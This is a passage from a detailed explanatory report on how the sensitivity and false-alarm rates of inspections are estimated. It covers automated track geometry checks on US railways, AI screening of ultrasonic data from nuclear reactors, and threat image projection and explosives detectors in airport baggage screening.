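The railway's machine found 40 of the FRA car's 50 defects, so its estimated sensitivity is 80%. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75 defects, or 2.5 per 100 miles. The two inspections together found 70, so both missed about 5. These estimates are rough because there are so few defects, and the 95% confidence interval for the machine's sensitivity is about 67% to 89%.

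The method depends on several assumptions, and it can go wrong in either direction:

- **The defects must be the same on both occasions.** If 15 new ones appear overnight and the FRA car finds 10 of them, *b* rises to 60 and the machine's estimated sensitivity falls to 67%, although it missed nothing new that was there when it passed.
- **Someone must match the defects correctly.** If location errors hide 10 of the 40 matches, the estimate falls to 60%.
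- **Both inspections must use the same definition of a defect, and count each one once.** If 5 of the FRA car's 50 are false alarms, the machine's sensitivity is really 40 / 45, or 89%.
- **The errors must be independent.** Suppose there are 25 more defects that neither car can detect, perhaps because they appear only under a heavier train. The machine's true sensitivity is then 60%, but the formula still gives 80%.

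Shared blind spots are the hardest problem to fix because two geometry cars use similar sensors. A human inspector would share fewer of them but tends to notice large deviations, which a machine also finds easily. The inspector's finds would therefore show the machine's sensitivity to large deviations and probably overstate it for small ones. The best check would use both a second geometry car and a human inspector, and separate the results by deviation size.

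Much of the necessary data should already exist. The waiver requires companies to report each defect's type, location and measurements, and whether a machine or a person found it. The FRA also reserved the right to run its own geometry cars on waiver track and compare the results. In the first eleven months of 2024, the FRA's cars recorded 8,452 geometry exceptions over 188,146 miles, or 4.5 per 100 miles (Federal Railroad Administration, 2024). That rate is above the waiver's limit, but it comes from different track and the definition of a defect may also differ, so it doesn't show that the companies' machines miss defects. Matching individual defects from both sources on the same track would show whether they do.

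Engineers could instead estimate the probability of detecting flaws of known size. *Application of MAPOD to Handheld Ultrasonic Rail Flaw Inspection* (Bruzek, Einbinder and Tunna, 2026) uses simulations to help estimate this probability for handheld ultrasonic testing of rails, and suggests adapting the approach to track geometry.

### The first year

Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026, and BNSF followed in its South territory on 5 April. BMWED says both railways have reduced human inspections under the waiver to once a week. It gives start dates of 1 July for CSX and 5 July for BNSF's North territory, and estimates that nearly a third of the largest railways' track would then be covered.

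In a letter to Congress, *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), the union BMWED analysed the first month's reports and counted about 3,573 defects found by people and 454 found by machines. These totals need some caution, because the figures for Union Pacific and BNSF South on the union's web page add up to about 3,170 and 247. The comparison also again mixes all types of defect with geometry defects. The letter's other findings are more useful. BNSF left more than 1,000 miles untested and Union Pacific more than 100, and a rate per mile tested leaves those miles out. Three Union Pacific routes also exceeded the limit for multiclass defects, which under the waiver should bring back twice-weekly human inspections.

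The letter also reports three derailments on Union Pacific's waiver track in just over a month. It doesn't give their causes or how many occurred on the same track in earlier years, so the derailments are not evidence that the waiver made derailments more likely.

Four trains derailed just west of Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026, on Norfolk Southern track that came under the waiver on 2 August. The Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports that two of the derailments came after that date, on 11 August and 23 October. But the company says it had not reduced human inspections in the region and was using machines only as a supplement. If so, fewer inspections under the waiver can't have caused either derailment.

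Opponents of the waiver want Congress to require both kinds of inspection. Before the FRA's decision, a group of senators (Cantwell, Kim and colleagues, 2025) asked the agency to refuse the AAR's request and make automated inspection compulsory instead. The Secure Tracks Act, introduced in both houses in 2026, would do much the same. In May, a House committee voted 35 to 31 to add the act to a large transport bill, according to Roll Call's *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee* (2026).

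*Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, 2026) requires human inspections twice a week on faster main lines. It requires machine inspections only three or four times a year on much of that track, compared with monthly under the waiver. A company that did the legal minimum would therefore inspect more often with people and less often with machines than under the waiver. The amendment also bars waivers for any alternative method that fails to detect "all defect conditions" in the safety rules. According to the FRA, no combination of available technologies could meet that standard.

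The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2026) approved the whole bill by 62 votes to 2, but it had not become law by November. After that month's elections, *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) urged Congress to abandon the bill and write a new one.

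## Nuclear reactor inspection: full detection and many false calls

Unlike the two sides in the US railway dispute, the nuclear industry can count the defects that inspections miss, because it tests inspectors and software on pieces of metal with cracks in known places. But a weld has no natural number of sound places, so there is no obvious way to calculate specificity. Cracks are also so rare in working reactors that analysts can check an AI's results for days without learning how many cracks it would miss.

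### Four miles of data

A pressurised water reactor has a thick steel lid with 60 to 80 small openings, called penetrations. Metal tubes pass through them so that operators can control the nuclear reaction. Heat and pressure can crack the tubes and the welds around them. Cumblidge, Doctor and colleagues (2010) note in *Results of the Program for the Inspection of Nickel Alloy Components* that US plants had reported more than 30 leaking control rod nozzles by mid-2002.

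During a planned shutdown, or outage, a probe moves over the inside surface of each penetration, sending in ultrasound and recording the echoes. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) compares the data for one lid to a distance of four miles, of which about a quarter of an inch, or one part in a million, deserves a closer look. An analyst takes about 90 minutes per penetration, so a whole lid takes roughly 100 hours, and analysts work in shifts around the clock.

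Inspectors also use ultrasound on *dissimilar metal welds*, which join a pipe to a nozzle made of a different metal. Different cracks show up best at different angles, so inspectors send the sound in at several, and each angle produces its own data to read. In both jobs, engineers call the defects *flaws*.

### Detection depends on size

Cumblidge and colleagues measured probability of detection (POD), or sensitivity at each flaw size, for human teams from Europe, Japan and South Korea, most of which inspected the same 27 flaws in test welds. They fitted a curve to each team's hits and misses:

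*POD(S) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β₁ − β₂S)]*

Here *S* is the depth of the crack, β₁ sets the height of the curve at zero depth, and β₂ sets how steeply it rises. These are the results for three teams that used ultrasound:

| Team | Flaws found (of 27) | POD at 5 mm | POD at 10 mm | POD at 15 mm | False call probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 24 | 62% | 94% | 99% | 14% |
| 13 | 22 | 37% | 83% | 98% | 7% |
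| 22 | 15 | 52% | 52% | 53% | 51% |

The false call probability is the chance that a team reports a flaw in a sound piece of weld about as long as a typical flaw. Each team's curve of detection probability against flaw size starts at this value, because a sound piece has a flaw size of zero. Team 22 found 5 mm cracks more often than Team 13 did, but it reported a flaw about half the time whether or not there was one. Its curve is therefore almost flat, and it did little better than guessing.

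Engineers often reduce the curve to *a90*, the flaw size at which POD reaches 90%. For Team 13 this is about 11 mm. Because a test has a limited number of flaws, they also quote *a90/95*, which *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026) defines as the upper 95% confidence bound for a90. If a team's a90/95 is 14 mm, we can be fairly confident that the team finds at least 90% of cracks that deep.

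How hard a flaw is to find depends on more than its size. Xia and colleagues simulated X-ray images of a weld with 105 cracks and had five inspectors read them twice. Detection varied appreciably between inspectors, but more between cracks. A tight crack that is easy to see can become invisible if its angle to the X-ray beam changes by a few degrees. A probability of detection (POD) of 90% can therefore be an average over many cracks that every inspector finds and a few that none do, in which case a second inspector using the same method would add little.

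### What a perfect score proves

If an inspection has a 90% chance of finding each flaw of a certain size, its chance of finding all *n* flaws in a test is 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 flaws and 4.7% for 29. If the inspection finds every flaw, the test therefore needs at least 29 flaws to support a claim of 90% detection with 95% confidence. With one miss it needs at least 46, and with three misses at least 76.

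More generally, the lowest POD that a perfect score supports with 95% confidence is 0.05 raised to the power 1/*n*:

| Flaws in the test, all found | POD is at least |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

"100% detection" is thus stronger evidence when the test includes more flaws. The calculation also assumes that the test flaws are independent samples of those that occur in service. If the 29 cracks in a test are all deep, or all copies of one crack, finding them gives little evidence that the inspection will find shallow or different ones.

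*Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with three experienced inspectors on the same 200 ultrasonic images, 86 of which contained a crack. The network found all 86 with no false calls. The inspectors' results implied 90% detection only for cracks of at least 2.7 to 5.6 mm, depending on the inspector. Their false calls ranged from 2 to 917. The paper describes the network's performance as superhuman.

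Software made the 86 cracks by altering the signals from three physical cracks, and the network had trained on other altered copies of the same three. Detecting all 86 would support a POD of at least 97% if the cracks were independent. If the network's success depends mainly on which physical crack a signal came from, the test is closer to three hits in three, which supports a POD of only 37%. Virkkunen and colleagues acknowledge that three cracks are too few and note that an industry standard requires 30.

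A perfect detection score also makes it impossible to fit the POD curve in the usual way, because the data don't show where detection starts to fail. Virkkunen and colleagues added 30 artificial misses at size zero so that they could fit the curve. *Guidance for Performing Probability of Detection Analysis for Nuclear Power Component Inspections* (Meyer and Holmes, 2022) lists artificial data points among the practices that existing standards do not cover or endorse. An a90/95 from a test with no misses depends partly on such choices.

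### A commercial model on test welds

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, tests inspection methods for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 2025 it tested Box, a commercial AI system from the Finnish company Trueflaw, on dissimilar metal welds containing mostly artificial fatigue cracks. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. A senior inspector compared every mark the model made with the known flaws.

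The model missed three flaws, and its "detection rate" was 92.5%. The slides use this phrase to mean sensitivity, so the test must have included 40 flaws, of which the model found 37. Its precision (positive predictive value) was 0.44, which implies about 84 graded marks, of which about 47 were false calls.

Elen and colleagues give 95% bounds of 81.5% to 99.2% for the model's sensitivity. The lower bound is below 90%, so the result doesn't establish 90% detection. Establishing it with three misses would take 76 flaws.

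Trueflaw supplied a newer version a few months later. Elen reports in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that this version found every flaw but had a higher false call rate. If the test had the same 40 flaws, this result supports a sensitivity of at least 93%. That figure would be lower if some of the 40 were the same flaw scanned from the other side of the weld.

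It isn't clear that the newer version is better at telling flaws from sound metal. Lowering the older version's threshold would also have found more flaws and raised more false calls, and neither presentation gives the new number of false calls. The newer version found three flaws that the older one missed, and missed none that the older one found. If the two versions were equally good, all three differences would favour the newer one by chance one time in eight.

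The change may still be worthwhile. If missing a flaw is as bad as 200 false calls, finding three more flaws justifies up to 600 more false calls. In this kind of inspection, a false call from the AI usually means an analyst has to take a second look, whereas a miss could leave a crack in a reactor pipe. As in the 100,000-item example, the AI should have a more lenient threshold if a person checks every flag than if it works alone.

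The number of false calls also depends on how the graders count. The model often marks the same flaw several times, because a crack can produce several echoes. In one sample output, it made six marks. The graders accepted two as detections and rejected the other four, three as repeats and one because its size was zero. They counted none of the four as false calls, so precision was 100%. If they had, precision would have been 33%. An analyst may have to look at repeats too, so the 47 false calls probably understate the extra work.

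The slides also give a "false call probability" of 44%, defined as "the likelihood that flaws will be incorrectly identified", which leaves unclear what the 44% is a share of. It can't be the share of marks that were false, because that was 56%. If it means what Cumblidge and colleagues mean by the term, the model flagged sound metal almost as often as Team 22 did, although it found a much larger share of the real flaws. The implied counts of 37 hits and 47 false calls are a better guide than the 44%.

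### False calls without a count of sound items

Calculating specificity requires a count of sound items. In breast screening, each woman counts as one item, but a weld is a continuous piece of metal. Elen and colleagues say that correct passes do not apply to a model that draws marks on a scan. They therefore appear to have left them out of the model's "accuracy" of 0.42, which is roughly the 37 hits divided by the total of hits, false calls and misses. A value below 0.5 on this measure does not mean that the model was wrong more often than a coin toss would be.

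If we divide the weld into pieces and count those, the specificity depends on their length. Suppose an inspection makes 20 separate false calls on 10 metres of sound weld. With 10 cm pieces, it wrongly flags 20 of 100, so specificity is 80%. With 1 cm pieces, it wrongly flags 20 of 1,000, so specificity is 98%.

Specificity can still be useful for comparing two systems on the same pieces. In another experiment, Elen and colleagues divided scans of one pipe into images and tested several research models on them. One model flagged none of the 327 images without flaws, while another flagged 183, so their specificities were 100% and 44%. Both found at least 97% of the flawed images, so they would have looked about equally good on sensitivity alone.

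For continuous welds, Cumblidge and colleagues instead counted false calls per metre of sound metal. To get a false call probability that they could put on the POD curve, they assumed that false calls fall at random along the weld:

*false call probability = 1 − exp[−λ × (L₁ + L₂)]*

Here λ is the number of false calls per metre, L₁ is the length of the piece of weld being graded, and L₂ is the average length of a false call. Both lengths matter because a false call counts if any part of it overlaps the piece. In the data, the lengths add up to about 10 cm, so two false calls per metre gives an 18% probability of a false call on the piece. If the lengths added up to 20 cm, the probability would be 33%. Comparing Box's 47 false calls with the human teams' rates would require knowing the length of sound weld that Box examined.

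For a tool that selects the data people will read, the *flag rate*, or the share of the data it marks, is often more useful. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research organisation, worked with Trueflaw to develop such a tool for reactor lids. EPRI's 2022 technical brief describes a trial on 78 penetrations at a US plant, in which the AI flagged about 2% of the data, reducing the amount to read from 4.4 miles to 463 feet.

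Only about 13% of those flags came from noise with no identifiable cause. More than half marked real disturbances from welds or mechanical damage, which an analyst has to judge. A harmless weld echo would count as a false alarm in the PPV, although EPRI wants the tool to flag it.

Flag rates also depend on the metal being inspected. In EPRI's other tests, the AI flagged less than 1% of the data from a new lid, but between 13% and 59% of the data from test pieces crowded with flaws. It flagged every flaw in the test pieces, but this is less impressive than it would be at a flag rate of 2%, because a tool that flags more than half of the data will include many flaws by chance.

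### How well people do

Box's sensitivity of 92.5% looks high compared with the human results. Ten of the teams in the study by Cumblidge and colleagues used ultrasound from outside the pipe, as inspectors often must. They found between 52% and 89% of the 27 flaws, with 0.6 to 4.8 false calls per metre. The three teams that found the most flaws also made fewer false calls than most of the others, so the teams differed in discriminability, not only in their thresholds.

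Most teams had difficulty detecting shallow cracks. Those using conventional ultrasound had an average probability of detection of 36% for cracks 5 mm deep, 51% at 10 mm and 67% at 15 mm. With eddy current testing, the figure was 88% at 5 mm, but this method needs access to the cracked surface.

None of this shows that Box is better than a good human team. It was tested on different flaws from the human teams, and a test with more deep cracks would raise anyone's score. The scoring also differed. Cumblidge and colleagues counted a hit only if the team's mark came within 10 mm of the flaw. Elen and colleagues relied on the inspector's judgement because the model's location data were too limited for such a rule. A fair comparison would give the model and the human teams the same scans and score them by the same rules.

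### Ringhals

In June 2025, analysts at Vattenfall's Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden used the EPRI and Trueflaw tool on reactor lid penetrations. ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing* describes this as the first use of AI to evaluate data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection. "Qualified" means an independent body, here the Swedish Qualification Centre, had tested and approved the method.

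*Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), guidance from the European inspection and qualification network ENIQ, describes several roles for such a tool. The AI may independently check a human analysis, alert a person who is reading all the data, limit the person's reading to suspicious areas, or work alone. Vattenfall wanted the AI to screen all the data before the analysts saw any, so that they could concentrate on the suspicious areas. ENIQ says that in this role responsibility for the unflagged areas passes to the model, so its qualification must focus on detection.

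The Swedish process had an open stage, in which inspectors tried the method on practice pieces they could study beforehand, and a blind stage, in which they did not know where the flaws were. Ringhals had no suitable pieces, so EPRI shipped some from the United States. The AI had to flag every flaw in the blind pieces before any analyst could start. It did, and the analysts then took their own test with access to the AI's flags and the full data. EPRI Journal quotes Leif Esp, a programme manager at EPRI, as saying everybody passed.

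This was a demanding test, since a single miss by the AI would have ended it. But EPRI Journal reports "100% detection" without giving the number of flaws. Detecting all of ten different flaws would support a sensitivity of at least 74%, and detecting all of 29 would support at least 90%. The test also had no comparison group working without the AI, so it is unclear how much the AI helped the analysts.

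Vattenfall used the tool in two consecutive outages. In the first, the analysts did not trust it, so they read all the data themselves. Esp says that within several days they were confident it was not missing anything. In the second outage, they relied on it from the start. EPRI Journal also gives an average flag rate of around 3%, based on earlier field trials, not on Ringhals.

### Trust built on empty data

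The analysts' check supports their confidence only if the data contained flaws, and EPRI Journal does not report any at Ringhals. On sound metal, an AI that finds every flaw can produce exactly the same output as one that finds none, so analysts who reread the unflagged data would find nothing wrong with either.

Suppose the analysts are unsure whether the AI finds 99% of flaws or only 50%, and both versions would flag the same amount of sound metal. By Bayes' rule, four miles of data containing no flaws would leave the odds between the two versions unchanged, and so would 40 miles. If the data contain five flaws and the AI flags them all, the odds shift about 30-fold towards the better version.

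Even with a few flaws present, the recheck would be a weak test of the AI. Suppose there are two flaws, the AI misses 20% of flaws, and an analyst who reads everything finds 70% of those the AI misses. The analyst then has only a 26% chance of finding a flaw the AI missed, and would usually finish the outage with no reason to doubt the AI. The chance is even smaller if the AI and the analyst tend to miss the same flaws.

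The recheck could still show that the software handled the plant's files correctly and raised few enough flags to be practical. ENIQ also argues that false calls can give an early warning. When an AI is given data unlike its training data, it may make more false calls and miss more flaws, but the false calls should appear first because there is so much more sound metal than flawed metal. EPRI saw something similar when it tried the tool on data from an unfamiliar inspection set-up. The flag rate rose to 13%, but the tool still flagged every flaw.

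But a model can also miss flaws without making any false calls. Elen and colleagues describe a research model trained on a steel plate with four saw cuts and tested on a pipe with three fatigue cracks. It flagged none of the 480 images, missing all 128 that contained a flaw, yet anyone monitoring only its false calls would have seen no errors. Its accuracy was 73%, because 73% of the images were sound. A steady flag rate at Ringhals is therefore only mildly reassuring, and the evidence for the AI's sensitivity has to come from the qualification tests and other data with known flaws.

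### The case for letting the AI read first

Thiago Seuaciuc-Osorio, who works on the tool at EPRI, told EPRI Journal that it matters whether analysts are at the start or the end of a shift, because nobody can stay focused for hours. An AI doesn't tire, and the Ringhals model is also "frozen", so it always gives the same output for the same data. ENIQ notes that people may perform differently in a qualification test than in a real inspection, whereas a model's performance should carry over from one to the other. Cumblidge and colleagues likewise treat their human results as an upper bound on performance in the field, because the test conditions were easier.

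In the US trial, the 2% of data that the AI flagged contained all the relevant indications, so they were about 50 times as common in what the analysts read as in the full data set. This may improve the analysts' own sensitivity, since people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

Whether the arrangement finds more flaws overall depends on how large this improvement is. If analysts read only what the AI flags, a flaw has to get past two filters:

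*overall sensitivity = AI's sensitivity × analysts' sensitivity on flagged data*

If analysts reading everything would find 80% of flaws and the AI flags 93%, the analysts must find at least 86% of the flagged flaws to keep overall detection at 80%. If focusing on a small part of the data raises their sensitivity to 90%, overall detection rises to 84%, but if their sensitivity stays at 80%, overall detection falls to 74%. An improvement from 80% to 86% seems plausible for analysts who would otherwise be tired from reading miles of data, but EPRI's figures mainly concern time, such as a trial in which the review took about four hours instead of four days (EPRI, 2025).

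The best evidence that the AI can find flaws people miss comes from another US plant, where analysts had overlooked or misjudged cracks in several successive inspections. EPRI ran the AI on the old data, and it flagged every cracked region each time. But EPRI chose this case because people had failed, so the comparison could hardly favour them. Showing that the AI is more sensitive overall would also require testing it on cases where people had found the flaws.

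The analysts at Ringhals had access to all the data, so they could look around a flagged area or return to a penetration that worried them. This is safer than the qualification process that EPRI proposed in 2022, in which candidates would see only the flagged regions. However, access helps only when analysts use it, and the more unflagged data they read, the less time they save.

A better way to keep checking the AI would be to add known flaws to each outage's data, much as airports insert images of fake weapons among real bags. EPRI and Trueflaw already trained the tool partly with virtual flaws, which are signals recorded from real flaws and digitally inserted into other scans. If operators added 29 different virtual flaws and the AI flagged all of them, they would have better evidence that it detects flaws than scans of any amount of sound metal could provide. They could also count how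 many of the flagged flaws the analysts then reported.

These test flaws should come from cracks that the developers have not used, or the test would have the same weakness as the one with three physical cracks. This matters especially for circumferential cracks, which run around the tube, because EPRI had no real examples to train the lid model described in its 2022 brief and used virtual ones instead.

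US regulators have not yet decided how to qualify such tools. NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* lists talks on an AI qualification protocol and on human factors at a meeting with industry in January 2026. In June, PNNL's *The Nuclear Materials Check-Up* (2026) reported that the laboratory was still evaluating an AI screening tool. EPRI Journal says that regulators support current uses, in which analysts stay involved, but that removing human review would require substantially more evidence.

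## Airport baggage screening: test images and alarms

Real bombs in cabin bags are so rare that an airport could run for decades without learning how many its staff would miss. Airports therefore add pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags to get a running estimate of sensitivity. A nuclear operator might add virtual flaws to its ultrasonic data for the same reason. Many airports also have machines that mark possible explosives, and a series of Swiss experiments has measured how often screeners act on those marks.

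*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that a screener looks at an X-ray image of each bag and decides within seconds whether it might contain a prohibited item. If the screener decides that it might, the bag goes to a secondary search, where another officer opens it or tests it for traces of explosives. A false alarm here is a decision to search a harmless bag.

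### Threat image projection

*Threat image projection* (TIP) adds a stored picture of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the object was a test image. If it was, the screener inspects the X-ray image again without it; otherwise, the bag is searched. The share of test images a screener catches is an estimate of that screener's sensitivity.

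Airports usually add test images to between 1% and 4% of bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million responses to such images by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The average screener saw 345 test images in half a year. For a screener who catches 85% of them, the margin of error on that rate is about four percentage points with 345 images and seven with 100.

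Comparing screeners takes more data when they all do well. Buser and colleagues calculated how many images an airport needs before 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners instead of chance. The number grew from 93 to 189 over the four years because scores rose and screeners differed less.

This kind of TIP records hits and misses but no false alarms, so a screener could score 100% by flagging every bag. The rise in scores may reflect experience, training or better recruitment, but the screeners may also have become familiar with the pictures or lowered their thresholds. An airport could easily check for lower thresholds by tracking the share of bags without test images that screeners send to a search. Almost all of these bags are harmless, so that share is close to the false-alarm rate.

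### Do test images resemble real threats?

Buser and colleagues compared TIP scores with covert tests, in which people working for the airport try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items in 1,184 covert tests. Their TIP scores were higher, reaching about 90% in the later years, so an airport should not expect a screener with a TIP score of 90% to find 90% of real threats.

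The scores are still useful for comparing screeners. Screeners whose TIP scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding a covert test item, equivalent to finding about 85% of items instead of 79%. Covert tests are an imperfect reference standard too, because airport staff choose the items and how hard they are to find.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate a sample of test images and found that 34% had visible artefacts, showed an unrealistic scenario, or both. If screeners learn to spot artefacts, their scores will overstate how well they find weapons.

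Artefacts in the test images seem to have a small effect on detection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, gave 600 of the images to 83 other screeners. One type of artefact, present in about one image in six, made the items easier to find. The researchers estimated that without it the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. A bigger problem is that many test images are easy. When the researchers left out a group of easier images, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower.

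### Do test images change behaviour?

Laboratory experiments have shown that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and TIP deliberately makes them less rare. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, 2.9% of bags had a test image, so the TIP score measures sensitivity at that prevalence. This is the right prevalence for predicting whether the screener would find a real bomb at the same checkpoint, because the bomb would arrive among the test images and the screener would be just as alert. The score would overestimate sensitivity at a checkpoint where TIP was switched off.

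Worse, the feedback could lead screeners to assume that a suspicious object is harmless if it isn't a test image. If one bag in 10 million contained a real bomb, screeners would see 290,000 test images for every bomb, and the assumption would almost always be correct. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only through TIP may start to make this assumption. They recommend frequent covert tests to remind screeners that a threat can be real.

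Airports are adopting computed tomography (CT) scanners, which produce a three-dimensional image of the bag. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, by Wang, Megherbi and Breckon, describes extending TIP to these images as a significant challenge.

### Alarms that a screener may clear

An explosives detection system draws a red frame around anything in the X-ray image that might be explosive. Some airports let the screener inspect the framed area and clear the alarm if it looks harmless. Others send every bag with an alarm to a secondary search. According to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss security research centre, sending every such bag to a secondary search is more common. In both cases, the screener still has to look for guns, knives and any explosives that the detector misses.

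If one bag in 10 million contains a bomb, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity raises about 560,000 false alarms for every bomb it detects. If 1% of bags contain a test explosive, and the detector flags these at the same rate as real explosives, its PPV rises to 15%.

Suppose that screeners clear 90% of the false alarms but also 30% of the true ones. For 100,000 bags, of which 1,000 contain test explosives, the results are:

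| | Search every alarm | Screeners may clear alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms searched | 900 | 630 |
| False alarms searched | 4,950 | 495 |
| Explosives cleared by mistake | 0 | 270 |

Clearing avoids 4,455 needless searches but misses 270 more explosives, or one for every 16.5 searches avoided. Clearing is worthwhile only if missing an explosive is less than 16.5 times as bad as a needless search, and nobody would accept that valuation.

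If one bag in 10 million held a real bomb, the same screeners would avoid about 1.7 million needless searches for each extra bomb they missed. At two minutes a search, that is more than 55,000 hours of work. Many people would still prefer to do the searches, but the choice is much less obvious than the results with test explosives suggest.

### How often screeners obey alarms

David Hügli, whose name also appears as Huegli, has run several experiments with professional screeners and simulated detectors. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners. CASRA gives the results for three detectors:

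| Detector | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | PPV | Alarms obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Strict | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Part-time | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The lenient and strict detectors both have a d′ of about 1.9, so they are equivalent to one detector at two thresholds. The part-time detector is the lenient one switched on for only a quarter of the bags. The PPVs imply that about 9% of the bags contained explosives, far more than the 1–2% that screeners see at a checkpoint, even counting test images and covert tests.

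Screeners found between 79% and 88% of the explosives that were easier to recognise, whichever detector they had. The lenient and strict detectors helped a lot with the harder ones, but screeners still found fewer than the detector had marked. With the lenient detector, they ignored about half of the true alarms on these harder explosives. They also cleared most of its false alarms, so their final false-alarm rate was about the same as with the other two detectors.

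Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, examined the effect of difficulty more closely. They randomly assigned 100 screeners to three groups and analysed the results of 98. One group judged easier images without a detector, another judged the same images with a detector, and the third judged harder images with a detector. Each screener judged 384 images, of which 16 contained explosives. The detector marked 12 of the 16 and raised 34 false alarms, so its sensitivity was 75% and its PPV was 26%.

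| | Easier images | Harder images |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms obeyed | 58% | 46% |
| False alarms obeyed | 13% | 8% |
| Explosives without an alarm that screeners flagged | 40% | 18% |
| Harmless bags without an alarm that screeners flagged | 9% | 3% |
| **Screeners may clear alarms** | | |
| Sensitivity | 54% | 39% |
| False-alarm rate | 9% | 4% |
| **Every alarm leads to a search** | | |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 80% |
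| False-alarm rate | 18% | 13% |

The sensitivities and false-alarm rates are calculated from the percentages above them. The figures for automatic searches depend on the assumption that screeners would treat the unmarked bags in the same way. On the easier images, screeners with the detector found more explosives than those without it. But on both sets of images, screeners with the detector would have found many more if they had acted on every alarm.

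Screeners also passed most of the explosives that the detector missed. Huegli and colleagues attribute this to excessive reliance on the detector, a form of automation bias. That may be part of the explanation, but the experiment had no group that searched the harder images without a detector, so it is unclear how many of those explosives the screeners would have missed anyway.

*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared the two arrangements directly in experiments with screeners from two airports. Automatic searches led to better detection than letting screeners clear alarms, but also to slightly more false alarms. Screeners with less than a year's experience gained the most from having a detector.

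Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions about alarms when a detector's PPV is below 50%, and CASRA specifies that screeners should be told to send every marked bag to a search. In practice, almost any detector would fall below that threshold. If 1% of bags contain test explosives, a detector with 90% sensitivity needs a false-alarm rate below 0.9% to reach a PPV of 50%. If the only explosives were real bombs, no plausible detector would come close to a PPV of 50%.

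An airport can search every marked bag only if there are few enough of them. CASRA cites simulations in which a checkpoint could search 5% of bags without extra staff, but says that searching 20% would be impractical. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, say that CT-based detectors can have false-alarm rates of 5% or less, so automatic searches should become more practical.

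### Did the detector cry wolf?

In the *cry-wolf effect*, people who have experienced many false alarms begin to ignore true ones. Hügli and colleagues interpret the ignored alarms in the 2020 experiment as a strong case of this effect. The results rule out its simplest version, in which only the number of false alarms matters. The strict and part-time detectors had the same false-alarm rate, but screeners obeyed 48% of the strict detector's alarms and 32% of the part-time detector's. They obeyed the part-time and lenient detectors, which had the same PPV, about equally often.

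CASRA notes that the share of alarms that screeners obeyed was close to each detector's PPV. This could mean that screeners had learned how far to trust each detector, but a perfect screener, who obeyed every true alarm and cleared every false one, would also match the PPV.

Obedience also rises with PPV even when screeners' trust stays the same, because more of the alarms are true and people obey true alarms more often than false ones. Suppose screeners always obey 58% of true alarms and 13% of false ones, as the 2022 group with easier images did. They would obey 27% of all alarms at a PPV of 30% and 36% at a PPV of 50%. In the 2020 experiment, the figures were about 30% and 48%. On this rough comparison, half of the rise could occur without any change in trust.

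The 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues fits the cry-wolf hypothesis poorly. They analysed results from 99 screeners who worked with an automated detector. The detector marked 75% of the explosives, and 32 of its 80 alarms were false. The screeners still found at least 90% of the explosives. Even if they found every explosive the detector missed, they must have acted on at least 87% of the true alarms. They acted on a far smaller share of the false alarms.

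However, the experiment did not directly test the hypothesis. Its three groups had different kinds of false alarms but the same number, so the results can't show what happens when false alarms become more frequent. In addition, the detector's PPV was 60%, and the explosives were of a kind that trained screeners recognise well.

Distrust does not seem to explain much either. In the 2025 experiment, screeners rated their trust in the detector at only about 3 out of 7, yet they obeyed most of its true alarms. In the 2022 experiment, trust ratings did not correlate significantly with how often screeners obeyed alarms.

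More likely, screeners ignored many of the alarms because they looked at the framed area and saw nothing suspicious. When the PPV is low, an alarm is weak evidence, so a screener who wants to avoid needless searches will clear it unless the image looks threatening. This would explain why screeners ignored more true alarms when the targets were harder to recognise, since the detector's PPV was the same for both groups in 2022.

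Those two groups seem to have differed mainly in their thresholds. The group with harder images obeyed fewer true and false alarms, but on the bell-curve assumption, the d′ for telling the two apart was about 1.3 in both groups. This comparison is rough because it uses group averages and each screener saw only 12 true alarms.

Researchers could separate a loss of trust from an inability to see the threat by showing two groups the same images of marked explosives and varying only the number of false alarms on other bags. If the group with more false alarms obeyed fewer of the true alarms, that would be good evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

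### Yes-or-no alarms and graded alarms

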